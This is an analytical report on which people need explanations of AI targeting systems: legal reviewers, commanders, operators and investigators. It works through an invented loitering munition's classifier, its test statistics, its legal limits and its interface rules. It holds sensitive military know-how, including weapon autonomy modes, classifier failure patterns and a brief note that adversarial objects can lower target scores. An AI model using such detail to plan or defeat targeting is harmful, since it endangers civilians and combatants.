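# What operators, commanders, legal reviewers and investigators each need explained about a weapon

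## The four people and the decisions they take

Armed forces use neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following written rules, to find and identify targets. Policies on weapons that use them often call for the weapons to be "explainable" but seldom say who should get the explanation. The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), calls for technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel" but does not list those personnel.

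Four people are the obvious candidates, and each takes a different decision.

| Person | Decision | Time available | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviewer | Whether the state may lawfully field the weapon, and under what limits | Months, before fielding | The design, the limits, the purchase itself |
| Commander | Whether to use it in a mission, where, for how long and against what | Hours or days | The area, the hours, the target type, the choice of weapon |
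| Operator | Whether to strike this object now | Seconds or minutes | Approve, wait or call off |
| Investigator | What happened, and whether anyone broke the rules | Weeks or longer, afterwards | Nothing about the strike, only what follows from it |

For each of the four people, the question is whether they need a model-level explanation, which is an account of how the trained model turns inputs into outputs, or only the operating envelope and good records. The operating envelope is the stated conditions in which tests have shown the system to perform, together with its error rates there and its known ways of failing.

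These are roles more than job titles. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone as the work of three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. In making that decision, the commander does the operator's job.

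The decisions also constrain one another. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, advises in its 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* that a reviewer may approve a weapon on condition that the force restricts its use. Those conditions then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, and the commander must plan within them. Information can also flow back to the reviewer, since the guide calls for a new review when new evidence about a weapon's performance emerges, even after purchase.

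### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words and explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something, such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed, that matches a generalised "target profile". The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do certain loitering munitions already in use.

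A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, or otherwise informs a strike, while a person takes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. Decision-support systems can be used in any phase, though Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is still more hoped for than practised.

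Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how their mistakes cause harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian car, the strike follows unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. That gives some protection, but less than it may seem, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias.

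A single machine can be either kind of system, depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where a person decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages the selected target on its own.

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, and the American definition, in Directive 3000.09, may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September with no report of a new text. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones, arguing that such software can "select and engage" targets as the directive uses those terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons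 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead.

### An invented munition and its classifier

The example here is an invented loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it dives onto a target. The commander draws a search area on a map. Inside that area, a classifier (a neural network that sorts what the camera picks up into categories) gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for "armoured vehicle" and flags anything above a set threshold. In confirm mode, the munition sends the operator a picture with a box around the flagged object and waits for approval. In automatic mode, it dives without approval. It is therefore an autonomous weapon system in automatic mode, while in confirm mode its classifier acts as decision support. The classifier is the most realistic part of the example, since CSIS describes automatic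 target recognition as already routine in Ukraine.

To train such a classifier, engineers start with many thousands of pictures that people have labelled "armoured vehicle", "truck", "bus", "tractor" and so on. The network takes in pixel values and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable weights, adds up the results, and typically passes the sum on only if it is positive. The network then outputs one score per category, scaled so that the scores add up to 1.

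At first the weights are random, so the scores are useless. For each picture, the training program calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the network's score for the correct label. For a picture of a tank, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network scores "armoured vehicle" at 0.9, and about 2.3 if it scores it at 0.1. The program then uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The engineers then freeze the weights and test the network on pictures they held back from training.

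In this process, whatever distinguishes a tank from a bus ends up spread across what may be millions of weights, and nobody writes down a rule about tracks or gun barrels. A single weight usually means nothing by itself, so people cannot read off the model's reasons for an output. This is called opacity, and it differs from secrecy because an engineer with the complete file can recompute every step of the arithmetic and still be unable to say why the score was 0.87.

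Opacity would matter less if training reliably produced the reasons its designers had in mind, but training favours anything that lowers the penalty. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on churned mud, mud may raise the score. The network also scores things that were absent from its training. An excavator with tracks, a rotating cab and a long boom will get some score for "armoured vehicle", whether or not anyone considered excavators.

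Blanchard and Bruun use the "black box" problem to describe both a system's opacity and the shortage of methods for evaluating when and how it might fail. One can be addressed without the other. A test team could learn a great deal about when the munition mistakes excavators for tanks without learning why.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three main rules that people must follow in every attack. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that the system cannot do it for them.

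The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A tank contributes by its nature. The ICRC points out that a civilian vehicle requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front contributes only while the army uses it that way. Circumstances matter even for a tank, since destroying one that has already burnt out is unlikely to bring any military advantage. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

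Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee before the attack, including indirect effects such as those caused by damage to a city's infrastructure. The number of people killed does not determine whether the attack was proportionate.

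Precautions are the practical duties involved in applying the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm excessive. "Feasible" means practicable given the military and humanitarian circumstances at the time, so a commander with two days must check more than an operator with twenty seconds.

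Autonomy moves these judgements earlier. States and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, so users must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. On that view, when the munition is in automatic mode, the operator's question about a particular vehicle largely becomes part of the decision to launch, unless a data link still lets someone call off the strike.

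### Article 36 and the states it binds

The legal reviewer's job comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that is party to the treaty studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. Because the test covers "some or all" circumstances, a reviewer can attach conditions to a weapon's use instead of only passing or failing it.

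The ICRC's guide counts a weapon as new if it is new to the state buying it, even if it is not new elsewhere, or if a modification has altered its function. The buyer cannot rely on a legal opinion from the manufacturer or another government. It has to consider the weapon's normal or expected use, but does not have to foresee every possible misuse.

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, which numbered 175 in June 2025 according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The page lists the United States, Iran and Pakistan as having signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey as outside the treaty. These six include several of the states with the most reason to buy the invented munition. According to the ILA American Branch (2016), a body of international lawyers, the United States decided against ratification in 1986, and a particular worry was that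 the treaty might give non-state armed groups the privileges of regular soldiers.

It is debatable whether states outside the treaty must also review weapons. The ICRC's guide says the duty "arguably" applies to all of them, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) is firmer and treats the article as codifying an existing customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. Both arguments support some kind of check more strongly than they support any particular procedure, and Article 36 itself does not prescribe a procedure. The United States conducts legal reviews as a matter of its own policy, and for most new autonomous weapons Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to give approval before formal development and again before fielding.

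### What each of them would ask about the munition

The reviewer would want to know what was in the training pictures, and whether the classifier can tell armoured vehicles from civilian ones in the places where the force expects to fight. The reviewer would also have to decide whether approval should cover automatic mode, whether it should cover use in towns, and whether a retrained network that the manufacturer sends next year would count as a new weapon.

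A commander planning a specific attack has narrower questions. They need to know whether the weapon will work in the local terrain and weather, such as a valley in haze, and whether anything else in the search area, such as an excavator clearing rubble, might score high as a target. They also need to know how long the munition can circle before the information about civilian movement is out of date.

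The operator sees a box on a screen and a score of 0.87, and needs to know whether the object in the box is really a tank, whether it is still taking part in the fighting, and who is standing beside it. The operator may also wonder what 0.87 means, and why the system marked that object and not the one next to it. A local explanation, which is a model-level explanation of one output, would answer the last question, and the operator would have to receive and understand it within seconds.

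Suppose the object was the excavator and the strike killed its driver. The investigator asks what the camera recorded, which software version was running, what the threshold was, which mode the crew had chosen, and what the person who approved the strike could see. The investigator also asks whether the same network, given the same picture, would flag the object again, which the others had no reason to ask.

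### "Who needs to know what?"

*How much understanding is sufficient?*, a Principles into Practice training card made with the UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, sets out what people in different roles need to know about a system. According to the card, operators need practical knowledge of how the system behaves, how it fails and where its limits lie. Decision-makers above them need a broader grasp of its capabilities and risks, and supervisors need a broader view of its performance. The card assigns knowledge of the model architecture and the history of the data to developers alone.

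That allocation leans towards the operating envelope for everyone near the strike. The card on sufficient understanding is meant to start discussion in project teams, and it offers no evidence that its allocation is right. It also has no entry for "examiners", a category that a companion card, Principles into Practice's *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, uses for people who audit, test or investigate a system. The companion card lists lawyers as examiners, so the category covers both the legal reviewer and the investigator.

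## Explaining a model and knowing its operating envelope

Knowing how a system behaves is different from knowing how its model works, but policy discussions often treat them as the same. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, treats explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency. A weapon can have some of these properties without the others, so a policy that requires only "transparency" does not specify what a manufacturer should supply.

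### Ways of explaining a model

A model-level explanation can be general, local or mechanistic. A general explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. One for the munition's classifier might be that tracks and a low, angular outline raise the score for "armoured vehicle", wheels lower it, and churned mud raises it slightly.

A local explanation of the classifier's score of 0.87 for the excavator might be a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the score, though heatmaps can mislead. It might also be a comparison showing that the score would have been 0.41 with the boom painted out.

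A mechanistic explanation describes the network's internal parts and what each one contributes. Researchers might find a group of units that responds to rows of dark, repeated shapes, and a later group that responds when such a row appears with a long, thin, horizontal shape. A tank with its gun forward would activate the later group, and so would an excavator with its boom lowered. This kind of explanation takes the most work because researchers must find the parts and then alter them to show that they do what they seem to do.

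An explanation can also be plausible and wrong. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation "introspective" if it comes from the process that produced the output, and a "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from fitting an account to the inputs and outputs alone. Many accounts will fit any finite set of outputs, but only one matches what the model did, and the reader may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have. Fidelity alone is not much use, since a printout of every weight would be perfectly faithful but unreadable.

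System-level understanding means knowing how the whole weapon behaves, including its camera, threshold, steering, data link and crew procedures. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of research by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, urges states to treat autonomous weapons as "systems of systems" instead of looking only at their AI. An engineer could understand the classifier very well and not know that the camera washes out the picture when the munition turns towards the sun. A crew could know about this problem without knowing anything about the classifier.

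### Predictability and understandability

The institute's main work on these two terms is Arthur Holland Michel's report *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). UNIDIR's release notice for the report, *Mystery Machines*, described the meaning of both terms as still ambiguous. UNIDIR (2021) later summarized the idea by saying that AI should do what people expect it to, for intelligible reasons.

Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do. A system can perform exactly as it did in tests and still surprise its users, because they do not know what it will encounter. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, the people who send it cannot predict its exact movements because they do not know what is in the tunnels.

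Understandability is how well people can grasp why a system does what it does. It depends on the person, the machine and the complexity of the surroundings. Spazian and colleagues conclude that it is not fixed and has no universal measure. Testers therefore can't check whether a weapon meets a contract's requirement to be "understandable" until the contract specifies who has to understand it and for what task.

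A weapon can be predictable without being understood, or the reverse. If the munition flags every tracked excavator it detects, its crew can predict that without understanding why it happens. A much simpler weapon might strike anything hot and more than six metres long. Anyone can understand that rule, but nobody can predict what the weapon will hit in a town whose traffic they have not seen.

An operating envelope records how predictable a system is. Testers establish it by observing what the system does, so it can describe an opaque model as easily as a transparent one.

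### An envelope entry for the munition

Suppose a test team flies the munition over armoured and civilian vehicles in two settings. A vehicle counts as flagged if the classifier scores it above the threshold at any point during one pass. All figures are invented.

| | Open country, by day | Town, at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Clear air, dry ground, vehicles 300 to 800 metres away | Street lighting, parked traffic, vehicles 300 to 800 metres away |
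| Armoured vehicles flagged | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 60% (60 of 100) |
| 95% bound | At least 88% | At least 51% |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 0.5% (10 of 2,000) | 4% (8 of 200) |
| 95% bound | At most 0.85% | At most 7.1% |
| Known failures | Flags tracked excavators; misses tanks under netting | Flags lorries half hidden by walls; misses tanks in deep shadow |
| Warning signs | Haze; several flags where no one expects armour | Scores that jump between frames; glare from headlights |

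The munition misses armoured vehicles four times as often in the town as in the fields, and flags civilian ones eight times as often. The bounds on these rates are also much looser for the town, because the team tested fewer vehicles there. The measured rate of flagging civilian vehicles in the town is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be 7%.

These figures apply to one software version and one threshold. With a higher threshold, the munition would flag fewer civilian vehicles but miss more tanks. The rates alone do not show how likely a flagged object is to be a tank, because that also depends on how many tanks and civilian vehicles are in the area.

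Warning signs are the hardest part of the entry to fill in because the classifier has no output for "unlike anything in training". Its scores for the usual categories always add up to 1, even when the camera is pointing at something that belongs to none of them. A warning has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate program that compares incoming pictures with the training pictures, or a crew member who notices that the flags make no sense.

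### How much a clean test record supports

Test teams are sometimes tempted to report that a system made no errors. How much this is worth depends on the number of trials. Suppose that the munition passes over n civilian vehicles and flags none. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

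(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. About 600 clean trials therefore support a claim of "under 0.5%" (the exact calculation gives 598). A claim of "under 0.1%" needs about 3,000 clean trials, and "under 0.01%" about 30,000. With one mistaken flag, the 3 rises to about 4.7, so 600 trials support only "under 0.8%".

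The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the team filmed 20 vehicles 30 times each, it has 600 pictures but closer to 20 independent trials, because a vehicle that does not confuse the classifier in one picture will probably not confuse it in the next. With no errors in 20 trials, the bound is about 14%.

It also assumes that the trials resemble the weapon's actual use. Six hundred passes over farmland without a failure are hardly evidence of how the weapon would perform over a town, and more passes over farmland would not help.

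### Accuracy figures for Maven

Armed forces seldom publish figures of this kind. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, is a partial exception. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article, cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. A shorter account on Nordot describes the task as identifying a tank and the bad conditions as snow.

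These data are from 2024 and do not measure Maven's accuracy today. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) distinguishes the models that recognise targets from Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no new accuracy figures for the models.

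The size of the drop is still useful, because a commander who knew only the 60% average would expect the models to work twice as well in snow as they did. An entry in the operating envelope would also need the number of trials, the rate at which the models labelled harmless objects as targets, and the analysts' own score in the same weather.

A change of terrain can also cause such a drop. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed 30% in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. These numbers are second-hand, though GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with Manson, also reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

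Recognition rates alone don't measure harm to civilians, which also depends on what people do with the detections. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

### A yardstick for needing to know

The rest of this report uses its own rule, not one from any policy or published paper, to decide who needs an explanation and who needs only the envelope. A person needs a piece of information if it could change a decision that they have the authority and ability to make.

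"Some possible content" means that the need exists before anyone knows the answer. A commander needs to know whether the search area contains a building site, even if it turns out not to. "Entitled" ties the need to the person's authority. An operator needs to know that the training pictures included no local buses because the operator can refuse to approve a strike on something that may be a bus, even though they cannot withdraw the munition from service. "Able" covers time and skill. A chart of the network's internal values cannot change what an operator does if it arrives ten seconds before the strike and the operator cannot read it.

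Statisticians use a similar idea when they calculate the value of information, which is zero if no result could change what the person does.

The yardstick has at least two weaknesses. Taken literally, it covers almost everything, because nearly any document could contain something far-fetched that would change a decision. It therefore has to be limited to realistic possibilities. It also leaves out reasons for explaining that have nothing to do with a decision. A family whose relative died in a mistaken strike may be owed an account of it even if they have nothing left to decide.

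### The tank-detector legend

People who teach machine learning often tell a legend about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but failed completely in the field. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The details vary between tellings, and nobody has traced the story to a documented project. But the mistake is quite possible, and it is the same kind of mistake as the munition's classifier responding to mud.

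Suppose the researchers in the story held back 100 photographs and the network made no errors on them. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is probably under 3%, but that bound applies only to photographs in which tanks and clouds go together.

By the yardstick, whoever decides whether to field the detector needs to know that it fails on sunny days, because that would stop the purchase. It is less clear that they need to know why. A test with tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud would have exposed the failure without anyone looking inside the network. Once the operating envelope includes "does not work in sunshine", a commander planning for a sunny day does not need to know the reason.

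The reason would matter in two situations. One is before anyone has thought of running the sunny-day test. A heatmap that highlighted the sky instead of the tank would have suggested it. The other is when the army has to use the detector in conditions it has not tested, such as fog or snow. Someone who knows that the network responds to brightness can make a fair guess about snow, which the test results for sun and cloud alone would not allow.

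### Wood's case that a known envelope is enough

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations of AI are far less useful to the people who deploy a weapon than to the people who build and repair it. In terms of the envelope, the argument runs as follows:

1. To use a weapon responsibly, soldiers must know when it will work and when it will not, and act accordingly.
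2. They can know when it works without knowing why.
3. Testing, training and experience with the weapon can teach them when an opaque system works.
4. An explanation during a mission would add little to that knowledge and might undermine it.
5. Responsible use therefore does not depend on explanations of the model.

Wood argues that soldiers can know when a weapon will work without knowing why, and points to ordinary weapons training, which does not turn soldiers into designers or repairmen. Many autonomous weapons already in service contain no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions and ship defences that react to the speed and heading of whatever is approaching. Their users need to predict what these weapons will do, but there is no model to explain.

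Wood replies that the tunnel example sets too high a standard, because no one can say exactly what a human soldier will do in an unknown tunnel either. Users need to predict what the drone would do if it met a particular thing, such as a locked door or a person. Wood compares this to working with animals in combat, where a handler can know an animal's behaviour very well without having a full explanation of it. Wood therefore puts more weight on people and machines training together than on explanations.

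The claim about explanations during a mission depends on how involved a person is. If the munition is in automatic mode with no data link, nobody can read an explanation. An explanation supplied beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and light in which the munition might encounter an object. It would be too long to use, and anyone shortening it might cut the factor that mattered. If an operator is watching, a short explanation may leave out what the system is about to get wrong, and a full one takes too long to read. Wood also worries about the effect on armed forces as institutions. If a system appears to explain itself, commanders may conclude that anyone with general training can run it, and stop paying for crews who know that system well.

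Wood assumes that developers act in good faith and try to comply with Article 36, that they set systems to be cautious, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer mistaken strikes, and that the systems do not go on learning once in the field. This caution offers only limited protection. If the force raises the munition's threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, it removes doubtful flags, but the munition still classifies an excavator that scores 0.97 as a tank.

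The argument about explanations during a mission is convincing, at least for fast engagements. The claim that soldiers can learn when an opaque system works is weaker. Wood concedes that training cannot include every scenario from every angle in all weather, so these systems will almost always be able to surprise their users. Wood also grants, for the sake of argument, that opacity might destroy users' ability to predict a system, but replies that explanations during a mission would not restore it. That may well be right, but it does not show that knowing the operating envelope is enough, because both could be inadequate.

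### The case that it is not enough

The opposing argument starts from the limits of testing:

1. An envelope covers only conditions that somebody has tested.
2. In war, a weapon will meet other conditions, and its users will not always notice.
3. How the weapon performs there depends on what its model responds to.
4. Somebody therefore needs to know what the model responds to.

Few people would dispute that an operating envelope covers only tested conditions. In war, a weapon can leave its envelope in several ways, some of which support the conclusion better than others.

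The simplest is that conditions change in ways nobody foresaw. UNIDIR summarises its 2021 report *Known Unknowns* as finding that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be anticipated, because the data they meet in conflict will not always match the data used in development and testing. A general explanation could help here, as with the tank detector in snow, but it would not be a reliable guide. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch military, warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that the explainability of object-detection models often degrades when the data shift. Explanations may therefore be least reliable at the limits of the operating envelope.

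The 3/n rule and every other statistical bound hold only if nobody is choosing the cases to cause errors, so they can't be relied on against a deceptive enemy. The munition flags 90% of armoured vehicles in open country. If the enemy discovers that a striped tarpaulin lowers the score, it will put one on every tank, and the 90% figure will no longer apply. Sheh and Monteath note that researchers have tricked image-recognition systems by slightly altering a picture or placing an extra object in the scene. The obvious remedy is to have a team attack the system before the enemy does. An explanation of the model would help that team, but it would also help the enemy if it leaked.

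Linked systems bring errors that no test of a single part will reveal. Spazian and colleagues describe how hidden interactions within a system, and between it and other systems, can create feedback loops. Suppose a tasking program sends a second munition to check every vehicle that one munition flags, and treats two flags as confirmation. In a town at dusk, each munition flags 4% of civilian vehicles. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same civilian vehicle only 0.16% of the time. But they run the same classifier, and if they see the vehicle from similar angles they will tend to make the same mistake, so the true figure could be close to 4%. Testing the two munitions and the tasking program together would show this, but separate explanations of each classifier might not.

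The remaining problem, the one in the tank legend, gives the most direct support for explaining the model. In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, June 2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, asks whether acceptable test results can justify using a system that may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. More testing of the same kind does not remove this worry, because a wrong reason that works in the tests produces the same scores as a right one.

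Testers should vary the conditions separately, so that tanks appear without clouds and without mud, but the number of trials needed grows very quickly. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and supporting an error rate of "under 0.5%" in every one would take more than 600,000 trials without an error. The testers would also have to think of all ten conditions. Explaining the model can narrow the search by showing which conditions the network responds to, and ordinary tests can then measure how much those conditions matter. This explanation is for the people who design the tests and those who decide whether to field the weapon, and none of it has to be given to a soldier during a mission.

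Boothby does not conclude that an unexplained system is unlawful. He expects states to require more trustworthiness where a failure would do more damage, and suggests that they may need to set thresholds for different uses. He grants that people also make mistakes, but thinks human mistakes are easier to diagnose and learn from. He also writes that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, from bias to enemy hacking, and test for all of them. Such a list is impossible if UNIDIR is right that some failures cannot be anticipated.

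### What people who work with AI want to know

Most claims about who needs which explanation rest on argument alone, but Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The group included former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and independent consultants. The interviews followed seven prepared questions, such as how someone had explained an AI system to the participant and what the participant needed to know to do their job responsibly. They lasted 23 minutes on average.

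Only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had, though the researchers had expected everyone to want more and better explanations. Several said they did not need to know how the system worked. Eleven of the 18 said they needed to know about the data, or to see what the system did with more kinds of input. Some wanted to know what data the developers had trained the model on, what biases those data contained, and whether they matched the situation at hand. Participants also asked for unusual "edge" cases, and Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works.

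Most of this is information about the operating envelope, or about the training data, which people need to judge how far to trust the envelope. The tools that researchers were building mostly produced local explanations, which are poorly suited to providing it. Participants talked more about how a system worked in general than about why it had produced one particular output.

Many of them also wanted to experiment. One participant described changing an input to see how the result changed, and checking the system's answer against their own analysis, to avoid giving a commander an answer without being able to say where it came from. Such experiments show people what a model responds to without examining its internals, so they fall somewhere between an explanation and a test. Others preferred to ask the developers directly, which works better in an office than in the field.

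Participants' job titles were a poor guide to what they wanted explained. Nearly all of them had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. This is a reason to base explanations on the decision a person has to make, rather than give one kind to all operators and another to all lawyers.

The study is small and drew its participants from the researchers' professional contacts. It recorded what people said they wanted but did not test whether having it improved their work. People can want explanations that would not change their decisions, or fail to ask for ones that would. The interviews were also about AI systems in general, and few people have had to answer for a mistaken strike.

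### The heavier demands of forensic work

Sheh and Monteath match kinds of explanation to their uses. They think a plausible account is good enough when a service robot surprises its owner, even if the account does not reflect the robot's actual process. The source of an explanation matters most in forensic and compliance work, where people need to establish why a system acted as it did or whether it meets a rule. A rationalisation that merely fits the outputs is not enough for this work, because the fault may lie in something the rationalisation does not cover.

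They also want forensic explanations to trace a model's behavior back to its training data. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heatmap might show that the network reacted to the shell. People would also need to know what in the training data caused that reaction to find out where else the system will make the same mistake and how to fix it.

This ranking is based on reasoning rather than interviews or experiments. The paper's view of what neural networks can explain dates from 2018, but its argument about purpose is less dated. Sheh and Monteath suggest that forensic users, who need the most faithful explanations, may also be the easiest people to present them to, because they have time and a strong interest in the answer. Sheh and Monteath believe that neural networks generally cannot readily supply such explanations, and they advise extreme caution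 in using any technique with that limitation for anything that may later need a forensic account.

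## What an operator needs to judge a single engagement

Suppose the munition is in confirm mode with its threshold at 0.80, circling over the edge of a town at dusk. It flags an object in a side street with a score of 0.87. The operator, several kilometres away, has about thirty seconds before a row of buildings blocks the camera's view.

| Step | What the operator must know | Where it comes from |
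|---|---|---|
| Alert | What the munition flagged and where, which mode it is in, what happens if nobody responds | Status display |
| Look | How old the picture is, what the object looks like, who is near it | Camera picture with a time stamp |
| Check | Whether present conditions are inside the operating envelope, what the classifier tends to confuse with tanks, whether anything else supports the flag | Briefing before the mission, other sensors, radio |
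| Approve or abort | How long the dive takes, how to stop it and until when, what the munition does after an abort | Training, controls |

### From alert to abort

The mode matters most at the alert, because it determines what happens if the operator does nothing. In confirm mode the munition keeps circling, but in automatic mode with a working data link it dives unless someone stops it. Both modes could show the same picture with the same box around the object, and an operator who has just taken over from a colleague could easily mistake one for the other.

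The picture the operator sees is already out of date. If the link adds a four-second delay, a vehicle moving at 40 km/h is about 44 metres from where the picture shows it. The operator also has to judge things for which the classifier has no output, such as whether the tank has burnt out or its crew is surrendering. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 conference panel at which Neil Davison of the ICRC made a similar point. Detecting the shape of a tank does not establish whether attacking it would be lawful at that moment.

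The operator needs the operating envelope to make this check. Suppose the search area contains 5 armoured vehicles and 100 civilian ones. In open country by day, the munition's test results imply that it will flag an average of 4.5 armoured vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones, so 90% of flags are right. In the town at dusk, it will flag an average of 3 armoured vehicles and 4 civilian ones, so only 43% are right. An operator in the town who reads a score of 0.87 as "87% likely to be a tank" would be badly wrong.

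Nobody can do this calculation in thirty seconds, and it depends on a guess about the traffic. The commander's staff can do it beforehand and tell the crew, "In town after sunset, expect more than half of the flags to be wrong." An operator who knows this will want evidence besides the flag before approving, such as a scout's report. Another pass by the same munition would help less, since its classifier may repeat the mistake.

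Once the operator approves, the dive might take twelve seconds. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 17 metres in that time, so a street that was empty at approval may not be empty at impact. The operator therefore needs to know how late they can still abort, where the munition will go if they do, and what it will do if the link fails during the dive.

The operator also needs to know whether the munition will flag the same object again on its next circuit. If the operator can't mark the excavator as rejected, they will have to reject it every time. If the chance of a mistaken approval is 5% on each circuit, the chance of at least one mistaken approval over ten circuits is about 40%.

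### What Directive 3000.09 requires of the interface

A US Department of Defense directive covers part of this list. It requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give "transparent feedback on system status", and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. These requirements are meant to let operators make informed decisions about targets. The directive's example of an understandable interface is one that clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, so a screen that left the munition's mode unclear would not qualify.

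For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify these features before fielding them. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. The training must cover the system's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

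The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* uses the word "explainable" in a paragraph on hardware and software design, alongside cybersecurity and protection against tampering. That paragraph is separate from the rules for the operator's interface. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the line was new in 2023 and connects it with the rise of deep neural networks and their opacity. The interface rules hardly changed from the 2012 version, which called for "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback on system status.

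The directive requires the technology to be explainable to "relevant personnel", who may well include operators, but the paragraph written for operators is about status and control. It does not mention the age of the data, a warning when conditions fall outside the operating envelope, or a second source of evidence. A manufacturer could arguably comply with a screen that showed none of these. The directive also does not require anyone to approve each strike, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so its "operator" may only be supervising.

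The 2023 text still appears to be in force, since there was no public sign of the overdue update by early December 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the update as a way to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. That alone would not change what an operator's screen has to show. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving target-recommendation software.

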